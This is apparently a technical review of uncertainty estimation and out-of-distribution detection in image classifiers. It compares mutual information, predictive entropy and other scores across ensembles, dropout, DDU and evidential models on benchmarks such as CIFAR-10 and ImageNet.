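A good first experiment would train ensembles and BNNs on the concentric circles with 0, 1, 10, 100 and 500 unused dimensions, using at least 20 random seeds per setting. The scale of the starting weights must stay fixed, because common initialisation rules shrink them as the number of inputs grows, which by Young's formula could hide an effect of codimension. The experiment should also shrink the outer circle at each codimension, say from radius 3 to radius 1.5. If the best metric changes with the gap between the circles and not with the number of unused dimensions, the explanation in terms of dimension is wrong.

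OOD points on the plane should be as far from the data as those off it. For example, the common centre of the circles and a point at height 1 directly above the inner circle are both at distance 1 from the nearest ordinary point. The experimenter would report every metric's AUROC separately for each group. The attack should use the target model's own gradients and look for the smallest change that works, so that the models can be compared on one scale.

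These experiments also need to check accuracy on ordinary data, because a less accurate model is usually more uncertain about ordinary inputs, and this alone can lower the AUROC. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) found that adding irrelevant inputs changes test accuracy and sometimes improves it.

Intrinsic dimension is harder to vary alone, because changing it also changes either the number of training points or their density. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell covered two flat planes with 450 points, and needed about four times as many each time they halved the spacing (1,682, then 6,498). In ten dimensions, halving the spacing would take about a thousand times as many. The number of points also matters, since Li and colleagues found that more training data can make OOD detection worse. The experiment would therefore have to run twice, once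 with a fixed number of points and once with a fixed density at a few low intrinsic dimensions.

A further comparison would separate intrinsic dimension from the number of unused linear directions, the subject of Izmailov and colleagues' theory. In a 500-dimensional space, a circle and a curve that bends through all 500 dimensions are both one-dimensional, but the circle leaves 498 directions in which the data never vary and the curve leaves none. If disagreement depends on unused linear directions, an ensemble trained on the curve should behave more like one trained on data that fill the space than like one trained on the circle.

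A follow-up experiment could test the same questions on images whose intrinsic dimension is known. MNIST is a poor choice because its intrinsic dimension is still undetermined, according to *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022), which suggests that common estimates are too low. Koulakis and Seibold provide 64 × 64 images of simple shapes that vary only in size, orientation and two coordinates of position. Holding some of these factors constant would give datasets of one to four dimensions, all with 4,096 pixels per image.

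For richer images, *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) describes a method that varies only 10 or 100 inputs of an image generator, sets the rest to zero, and shrinks the resulting images to 28 × 28 pixels. Changing the image size could then vary the codimension. According to *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), shrinking the images in some datasets reduces the number of pixels faster than it reduces the estimated intrinsic dimension.

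The analysis by Penrod and colleagues predicts that, in all these tests, pairwise KL will detect OOD points but miss attacked ones when the data has no unused dimensions. Expected entropy should catch the attacked points. As unused dimensions are added, pairwise KL should start to detect both kinds of points, whatever the gap between the classes.

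## Experiments that vary the ambiguity of the data

Ambiguity is easier to vary than dimension, because an experimenter can add ambiguous inputs to a test set and leave everything else unchanged. If every ordinary input in a two-class problem has a predictive entropy of 0.1 and every OOD input has 0.6, the AUROC is 1. If ambiguous inputs with an entropy of 0.69 then replace half of the ordinary ones, the AUROC falls to 0.5, because each OOD input has higher entropy than the remaining ordinary inputs but lower entropy than the ambiguous ones.

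Mutual information can still separate the two groups. Four models that give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09 have a predictive entropy of 0.60, like the OOD inputs in the example, and a mutual information of 0.30. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so it is at most 0.1 for the clear inputs. For the ambiguous inputs, it is near 0 if all the models output about 0.5. The AUROC of mutual information is then 1 however many ordinary inputs are ambiguous. This assumes that real models agree about ambiguous inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones.

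### Two paths between digits

Smith and Gal tested the assumption by turning one MNIST digit into another along two paths. The first path blends the two images pixel by pixel, so the intermediate images leave the data manifold. The second uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each image into a short code and a decoder network turns codes back into images. Blending the two codes and decoding the result produces a plausible in-between digit.

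Predictive entropy rose on both paths wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the decoded path but peaked clearly on the pixel path. The midpoints of 3,000 random pairs of digits showed the same difference. Smith and Gal suspect that ambiguous photographs also contributed to the poor results for entropy in their test on cats and dogs.

They then compressed MNIST images into codes of two numbers, so they could decode any point on a plane and map the dropout network's uncertainty across it. Between the clusters of digits, entropy was high and mutual information was low, as expected. Farther out, the map had "holes" where the decoded images were essentially nonsense but the network was very confident. It classified one of these images as a 2. Mutual information can't reveal these holes, because it must be low wherever predictive entropy is low.

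Smith and Gal attribute these confident regions, or holes, to the dropout approximation, which samples only networks close to a single solution. Combining the predictions of several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, removed some of the holes but not all. They show this improvement by visually comparing two maps and don't report a detection rate for it.

### Dirty-MNIST

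MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, so Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues generated more for *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). They blended the encodings of two digits, decoded the result, and drew several labels for each image from the probabilities that an ensemble assigned to it. Dirty-MNIST combines the resulting 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images with the same number of ordinary digits.

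The paper's detector, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), computes two scores from one network, feature density and softmax entropy. After ordinary training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the internal features of each class's training images. DDU treats an input as OOD if its features have low density under these Gaussians. If the density is high, the softmax entropy indicates whether the input is ambiguous or clear.

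Like the distance-aware models, DDU needs a network that keeps different inputs apart in its features. It encourages this with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, and spectral normalization, the same limit on stretching that SNGP uses. The table gives the AUROC for separating pictures of clothing from Dirty-MNIST.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
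| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy did about equally well in all three networks, while feature density was almost perfect in one and poor in another. However, clothing and ambiguous digits overlap less here than in the example at the start. Half of the ordinary images are ambiguous, so an overall AUROC of 0.84 implies an AUROC of at least 0.68 against the ambiguous half alone.

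These are single networks, so the table has no column for mutual information. Mukhoti and colleagues compared mutual information with predictive entropy in active learning, where a model repeatedly selects which unlabelled images a person should label next. An ambiguous image is a poor choice because the model learns little from its label. Their pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Each model started with 20 labelled digits and selected five images at a time, up to a total of 300.

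A network trained on images chosen by softmax entropy never got above about 50% accuracy, while DDU reached 70% with 240 labels. For an ensemble of three networks, choosing by mutual information also worked well, but choosing by predictive entropy fell further behind DDU as the training set grew. The differences were smaller when the pool contained only ordinary digits. Reaching 90% accuracy then took 155 labels with the ensemble's mutual information, 160 with DDU, 185 with the ensemble's predictive entropy, and 245 with softmax entropy.

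The active-learning test is strong evidence that ambiguity makes predictive entropy misleading, but the conditions favoured mutual information because over 98% of the pool was ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues had also used an ensemble's mutual information to discard junk images when they built the dataset, so the ambiguous digits that remained had low mutual information, at least for that ensemble. They trained new networks for the experiments, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

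### Why entropy often wins on curated benchmarks

On standard benchmarks, the advantage of mutual information mostly disappears. The next table gives AUROCs from the same paper. Each row uses an ensemble of five Wide-ResNets, except the last, which uses three ResNet-50s. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. ImageNet-O contains photographs from unfamiliar classes, selected because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently.

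| Training images | OOD images | One network, softmax entropy | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, mutual information | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.774 | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
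| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.555 | 0.594 |

Predictive entropy beats mutual information in four of the six rows. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to how people build such datasets. Curators remove unclear images, so expected entropy is low on ordinary inputs, and high predictive entropy almost always means the input is unfamiliar. Researchers who test only on curated data have little reason to look beyond predictive entropy. Of ten papers on the subject that Mukhoti and colleagues list, only two used mutual information with ensembles.

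This account explains why predictive entropy does as well as mutual information, but not why it does better. It probably does better because unfamiliar inputs also make each network less confident, which raises expected entropy. Suppose four networks give one of two classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 on an OOD input, and 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.6 on an ordinary input. Mutual information is 0.082 for the OOD input and 0.131 for the ordinary one, so it wrongly ranks the ordinary input as more uncertain. Predictive entropy ranks them correctly, at 0.693 for the OOD input and 0.341 for the ordinary one. Including expected entropy helps a detector while ordinary inputs are clear, but hurts it once many of them are ambiguous.

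### The entropy of a single network

Mukhoti and colleagues also argue that the softmax entropy of a single network is inconsistent on OOD inputs. They trained five networks on data with one input and two classes. The labels were mixed for inputs around −4 and 4, and there were no data between −2 and 2. All five networks had high entropy where the labels were mixed, but in the gap their entropy ranged from low to high, even though they had trained on the same data. The ensemble's predictive entropy was high both in the gap and where the labels were mixed, while its mutual information was high only in the gap.

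This must happen whenever mutual information works. If two inputs have the same predictive entropy but mutual information is higher by δ at the first, then expected entropy is lower by δ at the first, because it equals predictive entropy minus mutual information. Expected entropy is the average of the networks' entropies, so at least one network's entropy must be lower by δ or more at the first input. That network's entropy, used alone, would rank the two inputs in the opposite order to the ensemble's mutual information.

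For example, if four models give an unfamiliar input probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, each model's entropy is 0.056. If all four give an ambiguous input 0.5, each model's entropy is 0.693. Ranking inputs by any one model's entropy would therefore mark the ambiguous input as more suspicious than the unfamiliar one.

The proof compares inputs with equal predictive entropy, so it mainly concerns distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. A single network can still separate unfamiliar inputs from clear ones, which have much lower predictive entropy, as shown by the AUROC of 0.944 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

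### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

The case for mutual information assumes that it isolates epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) disputes this, arguing that mutual information peaks when the only candidates for the probability are 0 and 1, rather than when ignorance is complete. Someone who knows that the probability is either 0 or 1 knows more than someone who knows nothing about it. The paper concludes that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

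They also argue that epistemic uncertainty should depend only on how widely the plausible probabilities spread, not on where they lie. Mutual information fails this requirement too, because it is lower when the probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 than when it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85, a range of the same width. The paper gives the values as 0.04 and 0.08 bits (one bit is 0.693 nats), but integrating the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so this effect is small.

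A further objection, which matters more for OOD detection, is that expected entropy and mutual information can sum to at most log C, so an unfamiliar input that leaves every network unsure looks the same as an ambiguous one. Wimmer and colleagues think the mistake is adding the two parts. Before a model has seen any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum, and subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty would then imply that the data contain no ambiguity.

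Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information because active learning needs a measure of how much a model is expected to learn from a label. Kirsch says this only requires that training update the model on new data in an approximately Bayesian way. The two positions are compatible, because a model can lack information about an input even when training on its label would change the model little. A detector only needs unfamiliar inputs to score higher than ordinary ones.

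Wimmer and colleagues trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them separately on near-squares, which are ambiguous, and irregular polygons, which are OOD. A deep ensemble of ten networks behaved roughly as expected on the near-squares, but both its expected entropy and its mutual information rose on the polygons. This supports the explanation above for why predictive entropy works on curated data.

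The other model was a Laplace approximation, which takes one trained network and samples others from a Gaussian distribution around its weights. Mutual information made up most of its uncertainty about both kinds of shape, so that score alone did not separate ambiguous shapes from unfamiliar ones. This was not necessarily an error. The training set contained only clearly tall and clearly wide rectangles, so near-squares were unfamiliar as well as ambiguous.

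### Changing ignorance and ambiguity one at a time

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, point out that most tests check only whether each score rises when it should. Predictive entropy passes such a test for both kinds of uncertainty, because it contains both. A proper test must also check that each score stays still when only the other kind of uncertainty changes, a property the paper calls orthogonality.

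Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so de Jong and colleagues manipulated them through the training data. In one experiment they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In the other they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should change only aleatoric uncertainty. In both experiments they measured how strongly each average score correlated with the error rate. The table gives the absolute values of these correlations for deep ensembles. The last column is for three networks that started from the same ImageNet-pretrained weights and were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

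| Score and experiment | Ideal | CIFAR-10, from scratch | ImageNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, less data | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Mutual information, shuffled labels | 0 | 0.31 | 0.02 | above 0.9 |
| Expected entropy, shuffled labels | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Expected entropy, less data | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | above 0.9 |

Mutual information performed well on ImageNet, where it varied with the amount of data but not with the shuffling of labels. Pairwise KL did vary with the shuffling, with a correlation of 0.69. Expected entropy failed because it changed strongly with the amount of data. On CIFAR-10 it rose as the training set grew, although the images were no more ambiguous.

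The paper also argues that if hard images tend to be both ambiguous and unfamiliar, mutual information and expected entropy should correlate even when both are accurate. Researchers had inferred from the high correlation in benchmark studies that the split had failed.

The pretrained ensemble's mutual information was very low and followed the label noise almost as closely as expected entropy did. This is worrying because engineers often start from pretrained networks. The three networks probably disagreed little because they started from identical weights, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

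The test has two weaknesses as evidence about OOD detection. It uses averages over whole datasets, while a detector has to rank individual inputs, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge. A correlation also ignores the size of the change, so a score that changes slightly in step with the error rate looks as bad as one that doubles.

The assumption that shuffled labels leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged is also debatable, and Wimmer and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat with noise. If we estimate a coin's probability of heads from 100 tosses, the standard error is 0.03 when the true probability is 0.9 and 0.05 when it is 0.5, so we are less sure of the probability for the noisier coin. But mutual information is about 0.005 nats in both cases, because the larger variance is divided by a larger p(1 − p). A flat response to label noise is therefore a success if epistemic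 uncertainty means expected learning from the next label, but not if it means doubt about the probability.

### The collapse of mutual information in large models

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that ensembles of larger networks disagreed less, even though larger networks can fit the same data in more ways and so should disagree more. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks with two hidden layers, varying the width of the layers and the amount of training data. On MNIST, average mutual information fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks with little data, where they had expected it to peak. MC dropout gave similar results.

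Fellaji and Pennerath then used mutual information to separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. It worked well for wide networks with plenty of data. For wide networks with little data, the AUROC was below 0.5, so house numbers tended to score lower than the photographs. The same happened for narrow networks with plenty of data, which a general collapse in wide networks would not explain. They did not determine the causes.

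Kirsch proposes that a wide network behaves internally like an ensemble. The argument starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. The four models that give probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 have a mutual information of 0.637. If we pair each model that gives 0.99 with one that gives 0.01 and average within each pair, both pairs output 0.5. The mutual information between the pairs is then zero, although predictive entropy is still 0.693. The models within each pair still disagree, but the averaged outputs no longer show it. In general, as groups get larger, their averages approach the same prediction, so the mutual information between groups tends to zero.

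To test this, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups got larger, mutual information on house numbers shrank and the AUROC declined modestly. However, the number of groups also fell, and two predictions give a cruder estimate of disagreement than 24. A small regression experiment kept the number of groups at ten, and uncertainty still collapsed as the groups grew. So grouping does cause the collapse, but the decline in AUROC may partly come from having fewer predictions to compare.

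As Kirsch says, the step from groups of networks to a single wide network is a hypothesis. Kirsch supports it by claiming that, in the theory of infinitely wide networks, every random start leads to the same trained function. This is not true in general, because the starting function in that theory is random and part of it can remain after training at inputs away from the training data. The same is true of Young's formula for linear models.

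As with the log M bound, a large drop in mutual information need not harm detection if it preserves the ranking of inputs. When Kirsch repeated the MNIST experiment, mutual information fell for both digits and clothing as the model got wider, but the AUROC for separating them rose slightly. A threshold set on a smaller model would still fail, however, because almost no inputs would exceed it.

Disagreement can also disappear because the ensemble has improved. Andreas (2021), an informal note by Kirsch, considers an ensemble whose members get better at recognising OOD inputs, for example because they trained on outliers. Each member then gives every class nearly the same probability on such inputs. The members agree, so mutual information is near zero, while predictive entropy is close to its maximum. This ensemble would therefore fail as an OOD detector if mutual information replaced predictive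 entropy.

Kirsch tried to recover the hidden disagreement from a single wide network trained on MNIST. The method switches off different parts of the network to produce ten smaller ones, chosen to classify the training digits well and to differ from one another as much as possible. The smaller networks' mutual information came close to that of ten separately trained wide networks, but their predictive entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's softmax entropy. Because the method searches for differences, it may have created some of the disagreement it found.

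For large image classifiers, Kirsch used a simpler method. These networks usually average their features over the whole image before classifying it. Kirsch removed that step to get a separate prediction for each tile of the image, up to 49 in the ResNets. On new ImageNet photographs, disagreement between the tiles often predicted errors better than the original network's entropy did, although the probabilities were less well calibrated and Kirsch calls the results mixed. The photographs all came from classes the networks were trained on, so the experiment did not test OOD detection. The tiles may also disagree because the object appears in only some of them.

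## Benchmarks of out-of-distribution detection across image datasets

In a standard benchmark of OOD detection, researchers train a classifier on one image dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and hold back some of its images for testing. They then compute an uncertainty score for the held-back images and for images from a second dataset, such as house numbers, and report the AUROC. They call the second dataset near-OOD if its content resembles the training classes and far-OOD if it clearly does not.

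Penrod and colleagues paired each training set with a single OOD set. The larger benchmarks use up to five per training set, so they can show whether a result holds when the OOD images change.

### The newest comparison

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods with a software package of the same name. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The near-OOD sets were SSB-hard (49,000 photographs from classes easily confused with those in ImageNet) and NINCO (5,879 photographs without any ImageNet object). The far-OOD sets were iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and Textures. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set was CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD sets were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

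Each method used the epistemic score from the paper that introduced it. For deep ensembles, MC dropout and the other methods that sample several predictions, that score is mutual information. The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection, averaged over three runs. The column for catching errors gives the average accuracy on the remaining images as the classifier rejects more of the images with the highest total uncertainty.

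| Method | ImageNet, catching errors | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| MC dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| BNN | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
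| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

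The two credal methods did best at OOD detection. They represent a prediction as a set of plausible probability distributions instead of a single average. The credal wrapper, for example, builds its set from the predictions of an ensemble.

A deep ensemble improved on a single network by 0.041 on the far-OOD sets for ImageNet, but by only 0.006 on the near-OOD sets. The ensemble took about 25 hours to train, and the single network took 3. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant, needs no retraining and beat the ensemble on the near-OOD sets. It doesn't change any predicted class, but with more than two classes it can change how images rank by uncertainty. On ImageNet, the new ranking was better for OOD detection but worse for catching errors.

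*probly* ranks OOD images only by epistemic scores. The results therefore don't reveal whether the same ensemble would have done better with predictive entropy.

### Evidential models

Evidential deep learning and the posterior network had some of the lowest scores on ImageNet. Each uses a single network that outputs evidence for every class, which works like a count of similar training examples. Adding one to each count gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. A common uncertainty score is the number of classes divided by the sum of these parameters. With ten classes, this uncertainty score is 1 if there is no evidence and 0.1 if the counts add up to 90.

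The method works only if the network outputs little evidence for unfamiliar images. On ImageNet, the posterior network was barely above chance. On CIFAR-10, both methods were within 0.035 of the single network. The natural posterior network, a later version of the posterior network, scored only 0.256 on near-OOD images and 0.220 on far-OOD images on CIFAR-10, so it usually gave OOD images less uncertainty than in-distribution ones. Reversing its score would give 0.744 and 0.780, still worse than a single network.

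Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods and found that the two evidential classifiers were the best on ImageNet at giving wrong answers more uncertainty than right ones, as measured by AUROC. Nearly all the other methods scored within 0.014 of a single network. But the evidential classifiers also made more mistakes, and they lost their advantage when the researchers required similar accuracy. The AUROC for errors can favour a worse classifier if it makes many obvious mistakes, because those are easier to detect.

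### Near sets that are easier than far sets

The labels "near" and "far" are human judgements about what the images depict, and they don't reliably predict difficulty. The deep ensemble trained on ImageNet had an AUROC of 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO, both near-OOD, and 0.825 on Textures and 0.815 on iNaturalist, both far-OOD. *probly* reports separate ImageNet results for eight methods, and for seven of them NINCO was easier than both far-OOD sets. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, photographs of scenes (0.897) were slightly harder to detect than CIFAR-100 (0.901), the near-OOD set.

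NINCO's images may be easier partly because they are cleaner. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) made the dataset because earlier OOD sets for ImageNet contained images of ImageNet classes. They checked every NINCO image and released cleaned versions of samples from eleven older OOD sets.

Contamination lowers the AUROC predictably. Suppose 20% of the images in an OOD set show a training class, and a detector scores them like in-distribution images, so each has a 50% chance of outranking an in-distribution image. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on the genuine OOD images then gets 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, and even a perfect detector gets only 0.9.

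Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a second detector responds to photographic style instead of content and has an AUROC of 0.90 on both the genuine and the contaminating images. Its overall AUROC is then 0.90, which is higher than the first detector's, although it is worse at finding unfamiliar objects.

Benchmarks still include pairs of datasets with shared classes. Hofman and colleagues' 2025 paper on matching uncertainty measures to tasks used CIFAR-100 as an OOD set for an ImageNet classifier, although both datasets contain lions, leopards and tigers. Mutual information from a Laplace approximation reached 0.935. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, so they are blurry when enlarged for an ImageNet network, and the classifier may have been responding to the blur. Detecting blur would be useful in a system that receives damaged images, but this result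 is poor evidence that the score detects unfamiliar objects.

### Mutual information against other epistemic scores

The same 2025 paper, whose full title continues "One Size Does Not Fit All", compares mutual information with two other measures of disagreement. All three calculate epistemic uncertainty in the same way, but with different losses. They take the expected loss of the averaged prediction, assuming the true probabilities are those of a randomly chosen model, and subtract the loss that would remain if we knew which model it was.

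With the logarithmic loss, the recipe gives mutual information. With the Brier loss, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, it gives the number of classes times class variance. That ranks images exactly as class variance does. With the zero-one loss, which counts errors, the recipe gives

(1/M) Σ_m [ max_c p_m(c) − p_m(c*) ],

where c* is the class with the highest average probability. This score is zero whenever all the models have the same top class. If four models give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, for instance, mutual information is 0.045 but the zero-one score is zero.

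Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used each score to detect images from three OOD datasets. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three runs.

| OOD images | Method | Mutual information | Class variance | Zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MC dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace approximation | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
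| Scenes (Places365) | MC dropout | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
| Scenes (Places365) | Deep ensemble | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| Scenes (Places365) | Laplace approximation | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | MC dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Deep ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Laplace approximation | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

Mutual information scored highest in every row, but it never beat class variance by more than 0.013. A small gap is expected if class variance is the leading term of mutual information. The zero-one score did much worse because the models usually agree on the top class, even for OOD images, and every image they agree on gets the same score of zero.

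The gap between mutual information and class variance was much larger for a pretrained ImageNet classifier. With MC dropout and house numbers as the OOD set, mutual information reached 0.969 and class variance only 0.580. The zero-one score reached 0.857.

The number of classes is a likely reason. Suppose two models are given an OOD image, and each spreads its probability evenly over 50 classes, with no class in common. Mutual information is 0.693, its maximum for two models. But each probability is only 0.02 or 0, so the variances add up to just 0.01. Now suppose the models are given an ordinary image, and one assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two classes while the other assigns 0.4 and 0.6. Mutual information is only 0.020, but the variances add up to 0.02. Class variance therefore ranks the ordinary image as more uncertain. Networks trained on ten classes can't spread their probabilities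 nearly as thinly.

In the newer benchmark, *probly*, mutual information also outperformed these two alternatives. It won all 32 comparisons on ImageNet, which covered eight methods and four OOD sets, and most of those on CIFAR-10. The main exception was an ensemble whose members rarely disagreed, and all three of its scores were close to chance on CIFAR-10.

### Mutual information against entropy

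Schweighofer and colleagues also included total and aleatoric scores in their comparison. They trained four ensembles, one each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and Tiny-ImageNet, and tested each on the other three datasets and on photographs of scenes, which gave 16 pairs of datasets. On average, predictive entropy and the sum of expected entropy and pairwise KL performed best. Both measure total uncertainty. An epistemic score came first for only one pair, with Tiny-ImageNet for training and house numbers for testing.

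Aleatoric scores also beat epistemic ones. This is partly a matter of terminology, because the researchers' scheme can count predictive entropy as aleatoric, but expected entropy also did well. The researchers suggest that the datasets contain little noise, which matches Mukhoti and colleagues' explanation.

Mucsányi and colleagues reached a similar result on ImageNet. Their OOD images were ImageNet photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur, at the second of five severity levels. Expected entropy almost always detected these images better than mutual information did.

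This is compatible with the 2025 result, in which mutual information came first, because Hofman and colleagues compared mutual information only with other epistemic scores, not with predictive entropy or expected entropy. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, for example, predictive entropy narrowly beat mutual information in the tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, and mutual information beat class variance and the zero-one score in the 2025 paper. Mutual information can therefore be the best epistemic score on a pair of datasets and still do worse than predictive entropy. The 2025 paper's conclusion that mutual information "most reliably identifies unfamiliar inputs" is broader than its evidence supports.

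Active learning results on Fashion-MNIST also appear to conflict. Hofman and colleagues found that choosing images by the zero-one epistemic score worked better than choosing by mutual information, while Schweighofer and colleagues found that predictive entropy and expected entropy both beat mutual information. Again, the 2025 paper by Hofman and colleagues compared only epistemic scores.

### How far the two kinds of uncertainty overlap

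Expected entropy detects OOD images so well that it may be measuring something similar to mutual information. Mucsányi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two scores for 12 methods. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet and was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10. Corrupting the ImageNet images lowered the correlations only slightly.

Some correlation between the scores is unavoidable if ambiguous images are also rare in the training data. To estimate how much, the researchers measured each image's ambiguity by how much several people disagreed on its ImageNet label. This disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.45 with the models' epistemic uncertainty, so the researchers attribute the much higher correlations between the scores to the scores' formulas.

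That argument is weaker than it looks because disagreement among a few people is a noisy measure of ambiguity, with many ties where everyone agrees. Even the scores that best predicted this disagreement mostly had rank correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with it, so an epistemic score that reaches 0.45 tracks ambiguity about as well as any score in the benchmark. The true correlation between ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty could be well above 0.45.

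The Mahalanobis method provides better evidence that the overlap is avoidable. It measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of each class in several layers of the network. Its scores detected the damaged images best, were unrelated to human disagreement, and had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary network's output. So two scores can behave quite differently if they come from different parts of the network. Expected entropy and mutual information, by contrast, both come from the same set of output probabilities.

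Damaged photographs are also a questionable test of epistemic uncertainty. A blurred photo of a dog is less familiar to the network, but it may also be harder for anyone to recognise, so expected entropy should rise. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not reuse the human labels for more severely damaged images, because people might have voted differently on those. Expected entropy may therefore have succeeded in this test because it responds correctly to ambiguity.

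Schweighofer and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-10 and found that epistemic scores detected damaged images better than total or aleatoric scores at intermediate levels of damage. At the highest level, all three did about equally well. The results of the two studies therefore differ on which kind of score works best. The training sets could explain the difference, but so could the networks, since one study started from pretrained weights and the other trained ten networks from scratch.

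### How the rankings change

The table lists cases where the ranking of the scores depends on the data or the task. Numbers are AUROCs unless given as percentages.

| What changes | One setting | Another setting | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set (MC dropout, house numbers as OOD) | CIFAR-10: mutual information 0.835, class variance 0.830, zero-one score 0.701 | ImageNet: mutual information 0.969, zero-one score 0.857, class variance 0.580 | Hofman and colleagues |
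| OOD set (ensemble of five trained on CIFAR-10) | CIFAR-100: predictive entropy 0.921, mutual information 0.913 | Tiny-ImageNet: mutual information 0.909, predictive entropy 0.901 | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| OOD set (ensemble of ten trained on Tiny-ImageNet) | House numbers: an epistemic score is best | Every other set: a total or aleatoric score is best | Schweighofer and colleagues |
| Near or far (networks trained on ImageNet) | Near: single network's output 0.777, DDU's feature density 0.681 | Far: DDU's feature density 0.798, single network's output 0.779 | *probly* |
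| Severity of damage (ensemble of ten trained on CIFAR-10) | Intermediate: epistemic scores are best | Highest: all kinds are about equal | Schweighofer and colleagues |
| Task (Laplace approximation on ImageNet) | Catching errors: 1 − maximum probability (7.8% average error) beats predictive entropy (8.4%) | Detecting NINCO: mutual information 0.870 beats the zero-one score 0.809 | *probly* |

The last row compares two families of scores on the same models. The average error is the error rate on the images the classifier doesn't reject, averaged over all rejection rates. The zero-one loss gives the better total uncertainty score for detecting errors, and the logarithmic loss gives the better epistemic uncertainty score for OOD detection.

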